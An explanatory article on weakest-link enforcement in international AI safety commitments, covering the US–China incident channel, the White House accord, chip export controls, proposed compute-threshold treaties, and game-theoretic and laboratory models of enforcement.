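# Weakest-link enforcement in international AI safety commitments

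## AI safety commitments between states and who enforces them

Weakest-link enforcement is a problem when a rule protects everyone only as well as the least strict state enforces it. If forty governments forbid a dangerous kind of AI training but only thirty-nine inspect their data centres, a developer can continue the training in the fortieth country. Economists call the safety such a rule produces a weakest-link public good, a shared benefit whose level equals the smallest contribution anyone makes.

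In economics, a public good is something one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that nobody can withhold from people who did not pay for it. Street lighting is a common example. A lower chance that an AI system helps someone attack a power grid or design a pathogen also fits the definition, since countries that spent nothing on lowering that chance benefit along with those that did. Every government therefore has some reason to leave the spending to others, and no authority above governments can tax them for their share. For AI rules, the relevant contribution is enforcement effort, which includes turning away business as well as paying inspectors and customs officers.

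A commitment also needs verification and enforcement. Suppose states agree to a rule that nobody may train a model above a certain size without a licence. Verification means establishing whether a party has kept the rule, for instance by inspecting a data centre. Enforcement is whatever prevents a breach or responds to one, such as a seized shipment, a fine, or a sanction on a government that ignored the breach. Either can exist without the other. Everyone may know about a breach and do nothing, or a state may have severe penalties in law that it never applies because nobody detects breaches.

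### Compute, chips and thresholds

Many proposed AI rules apply to compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised AI chips, which carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The American company Nvidia designs the best known of them. Regulators like chips because, unlike files, they are physical goods that customs officers can stop at a border. They are also expensive, only a few firms make them, and large numbers of them sit in buildings that draw conspicuous amounts of electricity.

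Since chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. They measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations performed, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies, such as the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

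An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and real runs achieve less. At 40 per cent of that maximum, 1,000 H100s would finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. A run of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times larger, would take 100,000 H100s more than nine months.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

Most of the promises governments have made to each other on AI safety are declarations. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union recognised that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm and resolved to work together on the risk. The declaration doesn't limit anyone's conduct, so there is no compliance to verify.

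The newest commitment between the United States and China is slightly more specific and grew out of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led a first conversation on AI during the eighth round of trade talks in New York, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry briefing in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the American side used those talks to propose an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Days later, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

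Each government published its own version of the commitment. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) compares the two. The American text has the next exchange taking place "by" November 2026, and the Chinese text has it "in" November. The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for all AI, while the Chinese State Council's version uses "AI" throughout. These differences are small, but they suggest that little drafting went into the commitment.

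The larger gap is that neither government has defined "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out at the time that nobody outside could tell which events would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. In November, Bessent expected the dialogue to include sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and he described the channel as a direct way to warn of serious incidents. But on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information on who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument, from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that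 without shared criteria one government could misread a technical accident as an attack.

The public record does not make clear whether the November exchange took place. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific summit, and Bessent had implied beforehand that the dialogue would happen there. Two days before the summit, neither government had announced a separate date. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary of 24 November, still described the next round as due that month. The summit may have replaced the exchange, or the exchange may have been delayed.

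Trump and Xi did reach an understanding about weapons in Shenzhen. According to Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither government had explained how this would work. It is hard to see how either could check the other's compliance, since a human who approves every recommendation a machine makes is still "involved", and satellites cannot observe that involvement.

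Nobody enforces the US–China arrangements, and neither government has announced any consequence for a breach. A breach of the incident channel would also be hard to establish, because a government that kept quiet about an accident at one of its laboratories could claim that the accident was not an "incident". A hotline may need less enforcement than other commitments, because both governments gain from using it when a war could start by mistake. They have less incentive to share news that is embarrassing and that the other side would probably never find out.

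### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from the same few weeks, but it is a commitment by companies rather than between states. Six American companies signed it on 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, lists SpaceX as xAI, the name of its AI business. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

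The September text set no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, noted that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

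The accord has the beginnings of verification and almost no enforcement. It relies on an auditor hired by the company and a committee of the company's own board to notice a breach, and it provides no penalty if they do. A company that publicly promised an audit and skipped it might conceivably face a deception claim under American consumer law, but that would be an ordinary dispute about a broken promise. The administration has been considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but even then it would be one country's law for that country's companies. Any international use is further off. If governments agreed on a rule, one that already had outside auditors in its laboratories would have some evidence to show others that it was complying.

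### US export controls on AI chips

American export controls are different because officials enforce them and people go to prison for breaking them. Exporters need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. As of November 2026, the best chip that Chinese buyers could obtain under licence was Nvidia's H200, which Bessent placed in the company's second tier. That month the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, extending them to data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), says the new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply such companies with significant amounts of computing power.

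The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the US export control system, and the Justice Department prosecutes criminal cases. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. The bureau can also bar a firm from handling American exports, which may be worse than the fine for a company that trades in chips.

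American chip export controls matter here because they apply beyond American borders. A trader in a third country who resells a controlled chip to a forbidden buyer breaks American law, even if the sale breaks no local law. But American officers cannot search a foreign warehouse on their own authority, so the United States depends on the local government, as it has in Malaysia and Singapore, through which controlled chips have allegedly reached China. Although the controls carry real penalties, a foreign state can weaken them by failing to stop such sales. No other AI rule with serious enforcement applies across so many borders, apart from the EU's AI Act, which governs access to a single market.

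The United States imposed the chip controls alone, and China, their target, objects to them. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists them among the disputes that the November summit left open. The states through which chips pass did not negotiate the controls either, and their main purpose is to keep an American lead, with safety a secondary benefit at best. The controls are therefore limited evidence about how a treaty would fare, and they could mislead in either direction. Governments that had signed a treaty would presumably have more reason to police it than to police another country's trade policy, so the chip record may understate compliance with a treaty. On the other hand, the controls are enforced by a single rich state with influence far beyond its borders and a large intelligence service, and a treaty among equals might have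 no such enforcer. The mechanics of evasion and detection should carry over from the chip cases to a treaty, but the overall rate of compliance may not.

### What proposed treaties would require

No treaty in force limits the size of a training run, but researchers and campaigners have drafted several that would. The drafts tend to leave training below a compute threshold unrestricted or lightly supervised, and to ban training above it or allow it only under licence and with safety conditions. Governments would register large stocks of chips and the data centres that house them, and allow some form of outside inspection, so that compliance can be verified. Most drafts also need a way to deal with parties that cheat and countries that never join.

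The drafts' training thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, in the table that Koopmanschap and Barten published in July 2026. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The lowest threshold would therefore cover models weaker than GPT-4, while the highest would allow training runs about fifty times larger.

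The choice of threshold also determines how many governments have to be good at enforcement. A mid-sized company in any of dozens of countries could assemble a thousand H100s, which can perform 10^24 FLOP in a month. The hundred thousand chips in the other example need a site with the power supply of a city, and few countries have one. A strict threshold provides more safety in theory, but many more states have to enforce it, including some that have never inspected a data centre.

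### States that cannot enforce and states that do not want to

A government may enforce badly because it lacks capacity, meaning the laws, staff, equipment and information it needs to enforce. For example, a port's customs service may have no one who can tell an AI server from an ordinary one, and the law may give officers no power to hold a shipment while they find out. Or a government may lack willingness, which depends on how much it gains from enforcing compared with not enforcing. A country with excellent customs officers might also have a booming business in re-exporting servers, and its government might prefer that the officers focus on other goods.

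The two countries need different remedies. Training and equipment would help the first but do little in the second, where the officers already know what is in the crate. Money or threats might move the second, but threats would not help the first country's officers recognise a server. It is difficult for outsiders to tell the two cases apart, especially because an unwilling government has good reason to claim incapacity, which attracts assistance, rather than refuse openly and face penalties. Capacity is also partly a choice. A finance ministry that sees no benefit in inspecting data centres will not pay for inspectors, and after ten years the country really cannot inspect them.

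A large, rich state can also be the weakest enforcer. When the September dialogue with China became public, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control" for AI and that dialogue must not drift toward global governance, Stan reported. The American export-control system could probably enforce a limit on compute better than almost any other country's. If the United States joined such a limit and then let it lapse, the cause would not be a lack of enforcement capacity.

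## Why the least effort sets the level: the weakest-link model

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, explained weakest-link goods with a story about Anarchia, a flat island threatened by the sea. Each inhabitant decides how high a dyke to build along their own stretch of coast. Water that comes over the lowest dyke floods everyone's land, so all the islanders have exactly as much protection as the one who built least. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, concludes that an islander who learns that a neighbour plans a low dyke should build equally low, because extra height would cost money and keep out no water.

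### Three types of public good

Most of the economics of public goods is about summation goods, whose level is the total of all contributions. Sandler (2023), in a presentation for the United Nations, gives limits on greenhouse gas emissions as an example. Cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide helps equally whichever country does it, so a country can do nothing and still enjoy most of the benefit of everyone else's cuts.

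The largest single contribution sets the level of a best-shot good. If several countries could deflect an asteroid, one success would be enough. Free riding is a worse problem here, since each country would prefer that another launch the mission, and they may all wait.

Nobody can free ride in the usual sense on a weakest-link good. An islander who builds nothing cannot shelter behind the neighbours' dykes, because the sea comes in through the gap. Hirshleifer showed that, compared with summation, voluntary contributions therefore fall short by much less under the weakest-link rule, and by more under best-shot. He thought this might explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival can depend on each person doing their duty.

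Many problems between states work like the dykes. *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) lists measures against money laundering, which fail if criminals can find one country with lax banks. The later journal version adds the eradication of smallpox, which depended on vaccination reaching every country where the disease survived.

Brooks objects that Anarchia is a poor example because an islander can build a wall around all of their own land, including the side that faces the neighbour. On a square island divided equally between two people, this wall is three side-lengths long instead of two, so it costs 50% more, but it works whatever the neighbour does. The objection applies to states as well. A government that doubts its neighbours' enforcement can spend more on protecting its own power grid or hospitals, and to the extent that this works,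 the weakest enforcer no longer determines how safe everyone is. Such protection is expensive, though, and each country that stops relying on shared enforcement has to pay for its own.

### What each state chooses

Caparrós and Finus turn the island into a general model. Applied to enforcement, each state i chooses an effort q_i, and its payoff is

B_i(Q) − C_i(q_i), where Q = min(q_1, …, q_n).

B_i(Q) is the benefit state i gets from the safety level Q, which equals the lowest effort among the n states. C_i(q_i) is the cost of the state's own effort. Each extra unit of safety adds some benefit, but no more than the one before it, while each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. Rising costs are plausible for inspections, since the first inspectors can visit the obvious data centres and later inspectors have to search for hidden ones.

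Each state has a stand-alone level, the effort it would choose if every other state matched it. Caparrós and Finus call this the autarky level. At this level, the burden of a little more effort would equal the value the state places on the added safety.

Suppose all states enforce at the same level. A state that did more would spend more and gain nothing, because the minimum would stay the same. A state that did less would save money but lower the minimum for everyone, including itself. As long as the common level is no higher than that state's stand-alone level, it would value the lost safety more than the money saved. No state then gains by changing its effort alone, a situation economists call a Nash equilibrium.

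This reasoning holds at every common level from zero up to the lowest stand-alone level in the group, so there are many equilibria. It fails above that point because the state with the lowest stand-alone level would gain by cutting back. The others would then cut back to match it, since their extra effort would have no benefit.

When other countries enforce a weakest-link rule more strictly, a country has more reason to do the same, up to its stand-alone level. This differs from a summation good such as emissions cuts, where further cuts by others give a country less reason to make its own.

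All states prefer the highest of these equilibria, so Caparrós and Finus assume for most of their analysis that states reach it. They note that states would do so if they chose in turn and could see earlier choices. States that choose simultaneously could get stuck at a lower equilibrium, where all of them would like more enforcement but none wants to be the first to increase its own.

### Three unequal states

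In an example with three states, A, B and C gain 10Q, 6Q and 2Q from a safety level of Q. An effort of q reduces a state's net benefit by q²/2, so an effort of 2 reduces it by 2 and an effort of 6 by 18. At effort q, a little more effort reduces it by q per unit. Each state would want to stop where this equals its gain per unit of safety, so the stand-alone levels are 10 for A, 6 for B and 2 for C.

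The table gives their payoffs when all three enforce at the same level.

| Common level | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 10 | 2 | 30 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 0 | 48 |
| 6 | 42 | 18 | −6 | 54 |
| 10 | 50 | 10 | −30 | 30 |

Without a treaty, the highest level the three states can reach is 2, where C stops. If A alone went up to 3, its cost would rise from 2 to 4.5 and its benefit would remain 20. The states' total net benefit is highest at 6, where their combined gain from another unit of safety, 18, equals the combined cost of providing it, three times 6. A treaty that set enforcement at 6 would raise the total from 30 to 54, but C's net benefit would fall from 2 to −6, so C refuses.

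C enforces at 2, the level it would like every state to choose, and would do the same even if A and B did far more, so it is not free riding. A and B cannot go ahead without C. A level of 8 would maximize their joint payoff, but if they signed a treaty without C, any effort above 2 would be wasted because C would still enforce at 2.

Caparrós and Finus prove that this holds for any number of unequal states. A treaty can raise the level only if the states with the lowest stand-alone level join it, and those states do better by staying out. So without side payments, a treaty cannot be stable if it improves on what states would do anyway. In the example, moving to a level of 6 would gain A and B 32 together and lose C 8, so A and B could afford to pay C to agree.

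A treaty can also set the level too high. At 10, the level A would choose for everyone, the total falls back to 30 and B is no better off than at 2. A government that cares a great deal about AI risk might call 10 the safe level and anything less a failure, but a treaty at 10 would place burdens on B and C as large, in total, as the benefits to A.

### Identical states

If A, B and C all gained 6 per unit of safety, each would want to stop at 6, and 6 would also be the best level for the group. They could reach it without a treaty if each had some confidence that the others would do the same. Caparrós and Finus prove this for identical states in general.

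The same three states would badly need a treaty for a summation good. Without one, each would still contribute 6, making a total of 18 and a payoff of 90 each, because each counts only its own gain of 6 from another unit, even though that unit is worth 18 to the three together. If each contributed 18, they would get 162 each. Any one of them would then be tempted to cut back while the others kept contributing 18, so the treaty would also have to prevent cheating.

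For a best-shot good, one state would contribute 6 and end up with 18, while the two that contributed nothing would each get 36. Each state would want someone to contribute, but would prefer it to be one of the other two.

Inequality between countries therefore makes a weakest-link rule hard to agree on, and such inequality is normal in international politics. A country with leading AI companies, a large electricity grid to protect and many enemies will value a limit on dangerous training differently from a country whose main connection with AI is a port that handles servers.

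### Two reasons to stop at 2

C enforces at 2 because it gains only 2 per unit of safety, but a state might also stop there because enforcement is difficult for it. To include both reasons, we can write a state's benefit as bQ and its cost as cq²/2, where c is higher if the same effort is harder for that state. Its stand-alone level is then b/c, which rises with willingness (a higher b) and with capacity (a lower c).

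A state with b = 2 and c = 1 enforces at 2. So does a state with b = 6 and c = 3, which values safety as much as B does but pays three times as much for every inspection, perhaps because it has no trained inspectors and has to hire foreigners. An outside observer who sees only the level of enforcement can't tell the two states apart.

The two states would respond differently to help and pressure, however. If training or equipment cut the second state's c to 1, it would voluntarily raise its enforcement to 6. But if other governments pressed both states, as they are, to enforce at 6, the state that cares little would lose 8, and the state that cares but lacks capacity would lose 24. Moving the second state would therefore take a threat three times as large, even though it values the rule more.

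The group's ideal level, which is its combined benefits divided by its combined costs, differs too. With the original C, it is 18/3, or 6. If the third state instead has b = 6 and c = 3, it is 22/5, or 4.4, so governments that mistook incapacity for indifference would aim for a treaty that was too strict.

Lost business complicates the division between b and c. A state that re-exports servers loses trade according to how strictly it enforces, whatever the others do, so the loss belongs with the costs in the formula, even though it is a matter of willingness. One way to handle this is to subtract the trade lost per unit of effort from b. A state that gained 10 per unit of safety, as much as A, but lost 8 in trade per unit of effort would have a net gain of 2 and stop at 2 like C, even if its speeches about AI risk were sincere.

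Governments know their own b and c better than others do. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods*, find that when each participant's cost is private information, lowering even one participant's likely costs benefits everybody. Talking beforehand can also help, but it may be useless if participants can't say enough about their situation. If a government could only answer yes or no to a draft treaty, for instance, the others would not learn whether its difficulty was staff or money.

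### Laboratory evidence

Economists have tested the model in experiments with paid subjects. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, compared all three types of good. When subjects contributed one after another, free riding followed the theory closely, with the least under the weakest-link rule and the most under best-shot. The order of play matters because later players can see what others contributed and don't have to guess. When subjects had to submit sealed bids at the same time, which is harder, Harrison and Hirshleifer still found partial progress, though their groups were small.

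John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil got a much gloomier result in 1990 with larger groups. Crawford (1997) describes the design in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*. In each of ten rounds, between 14 and 16 people each chose a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to each other, then learned the lowest number anyone had chosen. Each person earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. If everyone chose 7, they earned $1.30 each, and if everyone chose 1, they earned 70 cents. Someone who chose 7 when another person chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

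All the subjects had the same payoffs, so in the model they had no conflict of interest and should have been able to settle at 7. However, Brandts and Cooper (2004) report in *A Change Would Do You Good* that by the tenth round the lowest number chosen was 1 in all seven sessions, and that 72 per cent of subjects were choosing it. Pairs who stayed together nearly always reached 7, but Devetag and Ortmann (2006) note in *When and Why?*, a survey of such experiments, that subjects who got a new random partner each round did not.

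According to Crawford, large groups fail because the chance that everybody else will choose a higher number shrinks as the group grows. Going one number higher costs a player 10 cents and brings in 20 if everybody else goes higher too, so it pays only if that is more likely than not. Suppose each of the others is 95 per cent likely to go higher, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them do is 95 per cent with one partner but only 46 per cent with fifteen, so a player in the larger group should stay put. For a government waiting on 39 others, the chance would be about 14 per cent.

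The experiment is famous but small. Fatas, Neugebauer and Perote (2004) point out that it rests on seven independent observations, because the people in a session react to each other and so count as one. Devetag and Ortmann report that several other teams have since repeated it with groups of 6 to 14 and seen the same collapse. Devetag and Ortmann nevertheless conclude from the wider literature that such failures are probably the exception, both in laboratories and outside. Subjects did better when effort cost less, when they had more rounds, and when they could raise their effort in smaller steps. Governments can take small steps by adding inspectors a few at a time, but more rounds are harder to arrange if each round is an annual budget.

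### Getting out of a low equilibrium

Brandts and Cooper tested whether a group that had already failed could recover. Their subjects played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four, called firms. In each round a subject chose to work 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours, and everyone's bonus depended on the lowest choice in the firm. For the first ten rounds the bonus was deliberately low. Working ten more hours cost a subject 50 points and returned 60 if all three colleagues did the same, so a subject starting from zero had to be about 94 per cent sure of each colleague for the extra hours to be worth the risk. By round 10, the lowest choice was zero in 45 of the 58 firms.

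The experimenters then raised the bonus in 48 of the firms, and 33 of these had a higher minimum ten rounds later. Of the 38 firms that had been at zero before the increase, 15 ended with all four people working the full 40 hours, while 11 were still at zero. A control group whose bonus stayed the same didn't improve.

The size of the rise made no difference. The largest increase got 7 of 24 failed firms to full effort, and the two smaller ones got 8 of 14. Brandts and Cooper think the rise worked mainly as a signal that let everyone expect everyone else to try again. Much of the improvement also lasted after they later cut the bonus. Of 19 firms whose bonus was cut, 10 had the same minimum effort nine rounds later, although effort fell sharply in the firms whose bonus returned to its original level.

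The Barcelona School of Economics describes a follow-up experiment in which managers could either raise the bonus or send messages to the employees. The messages were much more effective. This is encouraging for diplomacy, since governments can talk to each other freely. It also means that the 1990 groups, who played without talking, faced a harsher test than most states do.

Every subject in the 1990 groups and the four-person firms wanted the highest level and held back only for fear that others would. C's refusal has nothing to do with what it expects others to do. If A, B and C were stuck at 1, a summit or a modest reward might get them to 2, because all three would gain, but C would still reject 6 however much the others reassured it. Applying the laboratory results to a real group of governments therefore requires knowing whether the least strict government is afraid of acting alone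 or content with what it is doing.

The percentages do not apply to states. Students playing for about $25 in an afternoon can double their effort by pressing a key, while a government has to pass laws, find money and persuade its own agencies. Governments can also punish or reward each other in ways the subjects could not. Comparisons between versions of the same experiment are more useful. It seems reasonable to expect that many governments will find it harder to trust each other than two would, and that enforcement that demands a lot of each government will be more fragile than enforcement that demands little.

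The most important difference between these experiments and international commitments may be what participants can see. Brandts and Cooper showed subjects all four choices after every round, and they report that in a related experiment, far fewer failed firms recovered when subjects could see only the lowest choice. Governments often can't see even the lowest level of enforcement. If a country quietly stops inspecting its data centres, the others may keep enforcing for years at a level that no longer makes them any safer.

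## Which AI safety rules depend on the weakest enforcer

The dyke model assumes that the lowest effort alone determines how safe everyone is. AI rules range from nearly fitting that assumption to hardly fitting it. One way to sort them is to ask what would happen to everyone else if a single jurisdiction did nothing. The answer can differ between rules in the same treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), for example, proposes a compute threshold above which developers would face strict oversight, along with audits of their models and information security.

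The table shows whether each of six kinds of commitment depends on the weakest enforcer. One kind concerns a model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Another concerns alignment research, which is technical work on making AI systems act as their developers intend.

| Commitment | If one jurisdiction does nothing | Closest type |
|---|---|---|
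| Limits on dangerous training | Developers can train there | Weakest-link, among states with enough compute |
| Security of model weights | Thieves can copy models stored there | Weakest-link, among states that host the weights |
| Pre-release testing | Untested models can spread from there | Weakest-link for models anyone can download |
| Chip controls | Some chips leak out through it | Loses strength gradually |
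| Incident reporting | Others don't hear about its incidents | Summation |
| Alignment research | Others can still make the discovery | Best-shot |

### Rules that can fail in one place

A limit on training is the closest to Hirshleifer's island. If a model is dangerous enough to cause harm across borders, it matters little where it was trained. The teaching programme AI Safety Fundamentals points out that a single actor with good intentions could cause a catastrophe even if most decision makers choose well. But a training run slightly above the limit might produce a harmless model, so one lax state does not reduce everyone's safety to nothing.

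Lapses in the security of model weights are harder to correct. A government that discovers an illegal training run halfway through can shut it down, but nobody can recall a copied file. However, the developer decides how many links there are, whereas the islanders could not shorten their coastline. A company that serves customers from data centres in ten countries depends on security in all ten, but it could reduce that to one by keeping its weights in a single country.

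Whether a testing rule depends on the weakest enforcer varies with how the developer releases the model. According to a commentary from the Toda Peace Institute, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares advanced AI to aircraft, which should pass independent tests before release and stay on the ground if they fail. A country can keep an uncertified aircraft out of its airspace, and it can also stop a foreign company from selling its citizens access to an untested model hosted on the company's servers. That protects those citizens from a faulty product, but not from a criminal abroad who uses the same model to attack them. If the developer publishes the weights, a ban on sales achieves very little.

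### Rules that weaken gradually or add up

Chip controls aim to limit how many chips a buyer gets. If one country stops policing its exports, the buyer's supply grows by the number of chips smuggled through that country. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. For comparison, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A $3 billion leak is serious, but the controls can still leave the buyer with far fewer chips than it would have bought without them.

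Chip controls can behave more like a weakest-link rule for two reasons. Smugglers can choose the most permissive route, so a country that tightens enforcement may only send them elsewhere. The buyer may also need a fixed number of chips for a training run, and once that many have arrived, stopping the next shipment won't prevent the run.

Each incident report adds to what governments can learn about accidents. If one of forty governments reports nothing, the other thirty-nine can still learn from each other's reports, although they lose more if the missing reports are from a government that is home to a leading AI company. Warnings are different, because often only the government where an accident happened knows about it and can warn the others. This is why the US–China incident channel depends so heavily on both governments being willing to use it.

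Countries can easily share some safety work without sharing advances in AI capabilities. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) give testing protocols and incident-response procedures as examples. They argue that much alignment research is harder to separate from capabilities, since a technique that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful to a rival.

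They give formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification, as a possible best-shot good, because one laboratory's breakthrough could serve everyone. The theory predicts more free riding on best-shot goods than on any other kind, but in this case companies have their own reasons to fund the work. An assistant that ignores its instructions is hard to sell, and *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) notes that alignment work has commercial value as well as safety value.

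But a discovery protects people only if developers use it, and a rule requiring them to do so is another weakest-link rule. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) therefore considers two separate bodies: a joint research project to find safety methods faster, and an organisation that sets standards and helps governments around the world implement them.

### From a minimum to a probability

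Even for training limits and weights, the strict minimum is too severe. It implies that once one state is lax, extra enforcement anywhere else is worthless. In practice a lax state may go years without a breach, and a careful one may suffer one tomorrow. It is more realistic to give each state i a probability p_i that someone breaks the rule there in a given year. If breaches in different states are independent, then

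P(no breach) = (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n).

Suppose four states each have a 1% annual risk of a breach and a fifth has a 30% risk. The chance of a year with no breach is 0.99⁴ × 0.70, or 67%. Halving the fifth state's risk raises that chance to 82%. Removing all risk from the other four, which no real government could do, raises it only to 70%. Over five years, the chance of no breach is 14% if nothing changes and 36% if the fifth state halves its risk.

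Careful states can still reduce the overall risk of a breach by improving. Cutting the fifth state's risk by one percentage point raises the chance of no breach by 0.96 points, and the same cut in one of the other states raises it by 0.68. The second figure shrinks as the fifth state gets worse and reaches zero if a breach there is certain, which is the extreme case where the strict weakest-link rule applies.

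In the formula, the chance of a breach also depends on the number of states, which the minimum leaves out. If forty states each have a 1% risk of a breach, the chance of no breach is 67%, the same as for the group of five with one bad enforcer. A treaty can therefore fail often even if no member is especially weak.

Treating breaches in different states as independent simplifies the calculation, but the assumption is probably wrong. If a developer turned away by the fifth state tries the other four, their risks rise, and halving the fifth state's risk helps less than the formula suggests. If all the states relied on the same faulty inspection software, breaches would tend to occur together, and years without any would be more common. Nobody knows the real probabilities either, partly because undetected breaches leave no record. The formula is useful for identifying where an improvement would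 help most, but much less useful for forecasting.

### Cheaper AI adds links

A state belongs in the product only if somebody could break the rule there. If its data centres are too small for a training run above the threshold, its risk is zero, however weak its laws are. Few sites can host the largest runs, and the concentrated supply of chips helps keep it that way. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, Epoch AI estimates. But the best-known laboratories do not own most of the world's compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of it in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

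The number of links grows as AI becomes cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls fastest when a score is first reached, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Earlier estimates that used other methods, cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025), range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year.

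TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling* (2026) noted that these figures describe the cost of running a model. Compute thresholds count the operations used to train one, and either can change without the other. OpenAI's cheaper model costs almost nothing per question, but a company with enormous data centres trained it, so its price doesn't show that a small country could have done so. Prices may also fall simply because competitors catch up and the first company can no longer charge a premium.

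Training is also getting more efficient because better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, as Epoch AI explains in its work on a capabilities index. If, for illustration, the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in a little over six years. 1,000 H100s could do that much computation in a month. Someone who used the 13-fold figure by mistake would expect the same drop in under three years. At either rate, regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover equally dangerous models, and each reduction would bring in more states.

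For rules about using models, the number of enforcers that matter grows sooner. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the most advanced models. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because the leading companies' models are also getting cheaper to run. That gives ordinary customers a good reason to stay with those companies, but it would not persuade someone who wants an open model because its safeguards can be removed.

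### A shared good or a race between leaders

Many proposals treat AI safety as something all countries should provide together. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) puts the United Nations at the centre of this effort and describes "People-Centered and AI for Good" as the basis for a global consensus. Blomquist and colleagues examine the idea more critically. For weakest-link problems, they give priority to basic safety capabilities and monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI, much as disease control needs surveillance everywhere. Since people use AI in practically every country, this approach treats every country as a possible weakest link. That may be right for rules about using models, but for limits on training it would spread scarce inspectors over many places where no breach could happen.

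Blomquist and colleagues also warn that if safety is everyone's responsibility, the leading developers and states may feel less responsible, although they have the most power to act. Developing countries may object that strict rules would slow their growth because of a risk that others created. Climate negotiators answered a similar objection with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which countries share a goal but carry different burdens.

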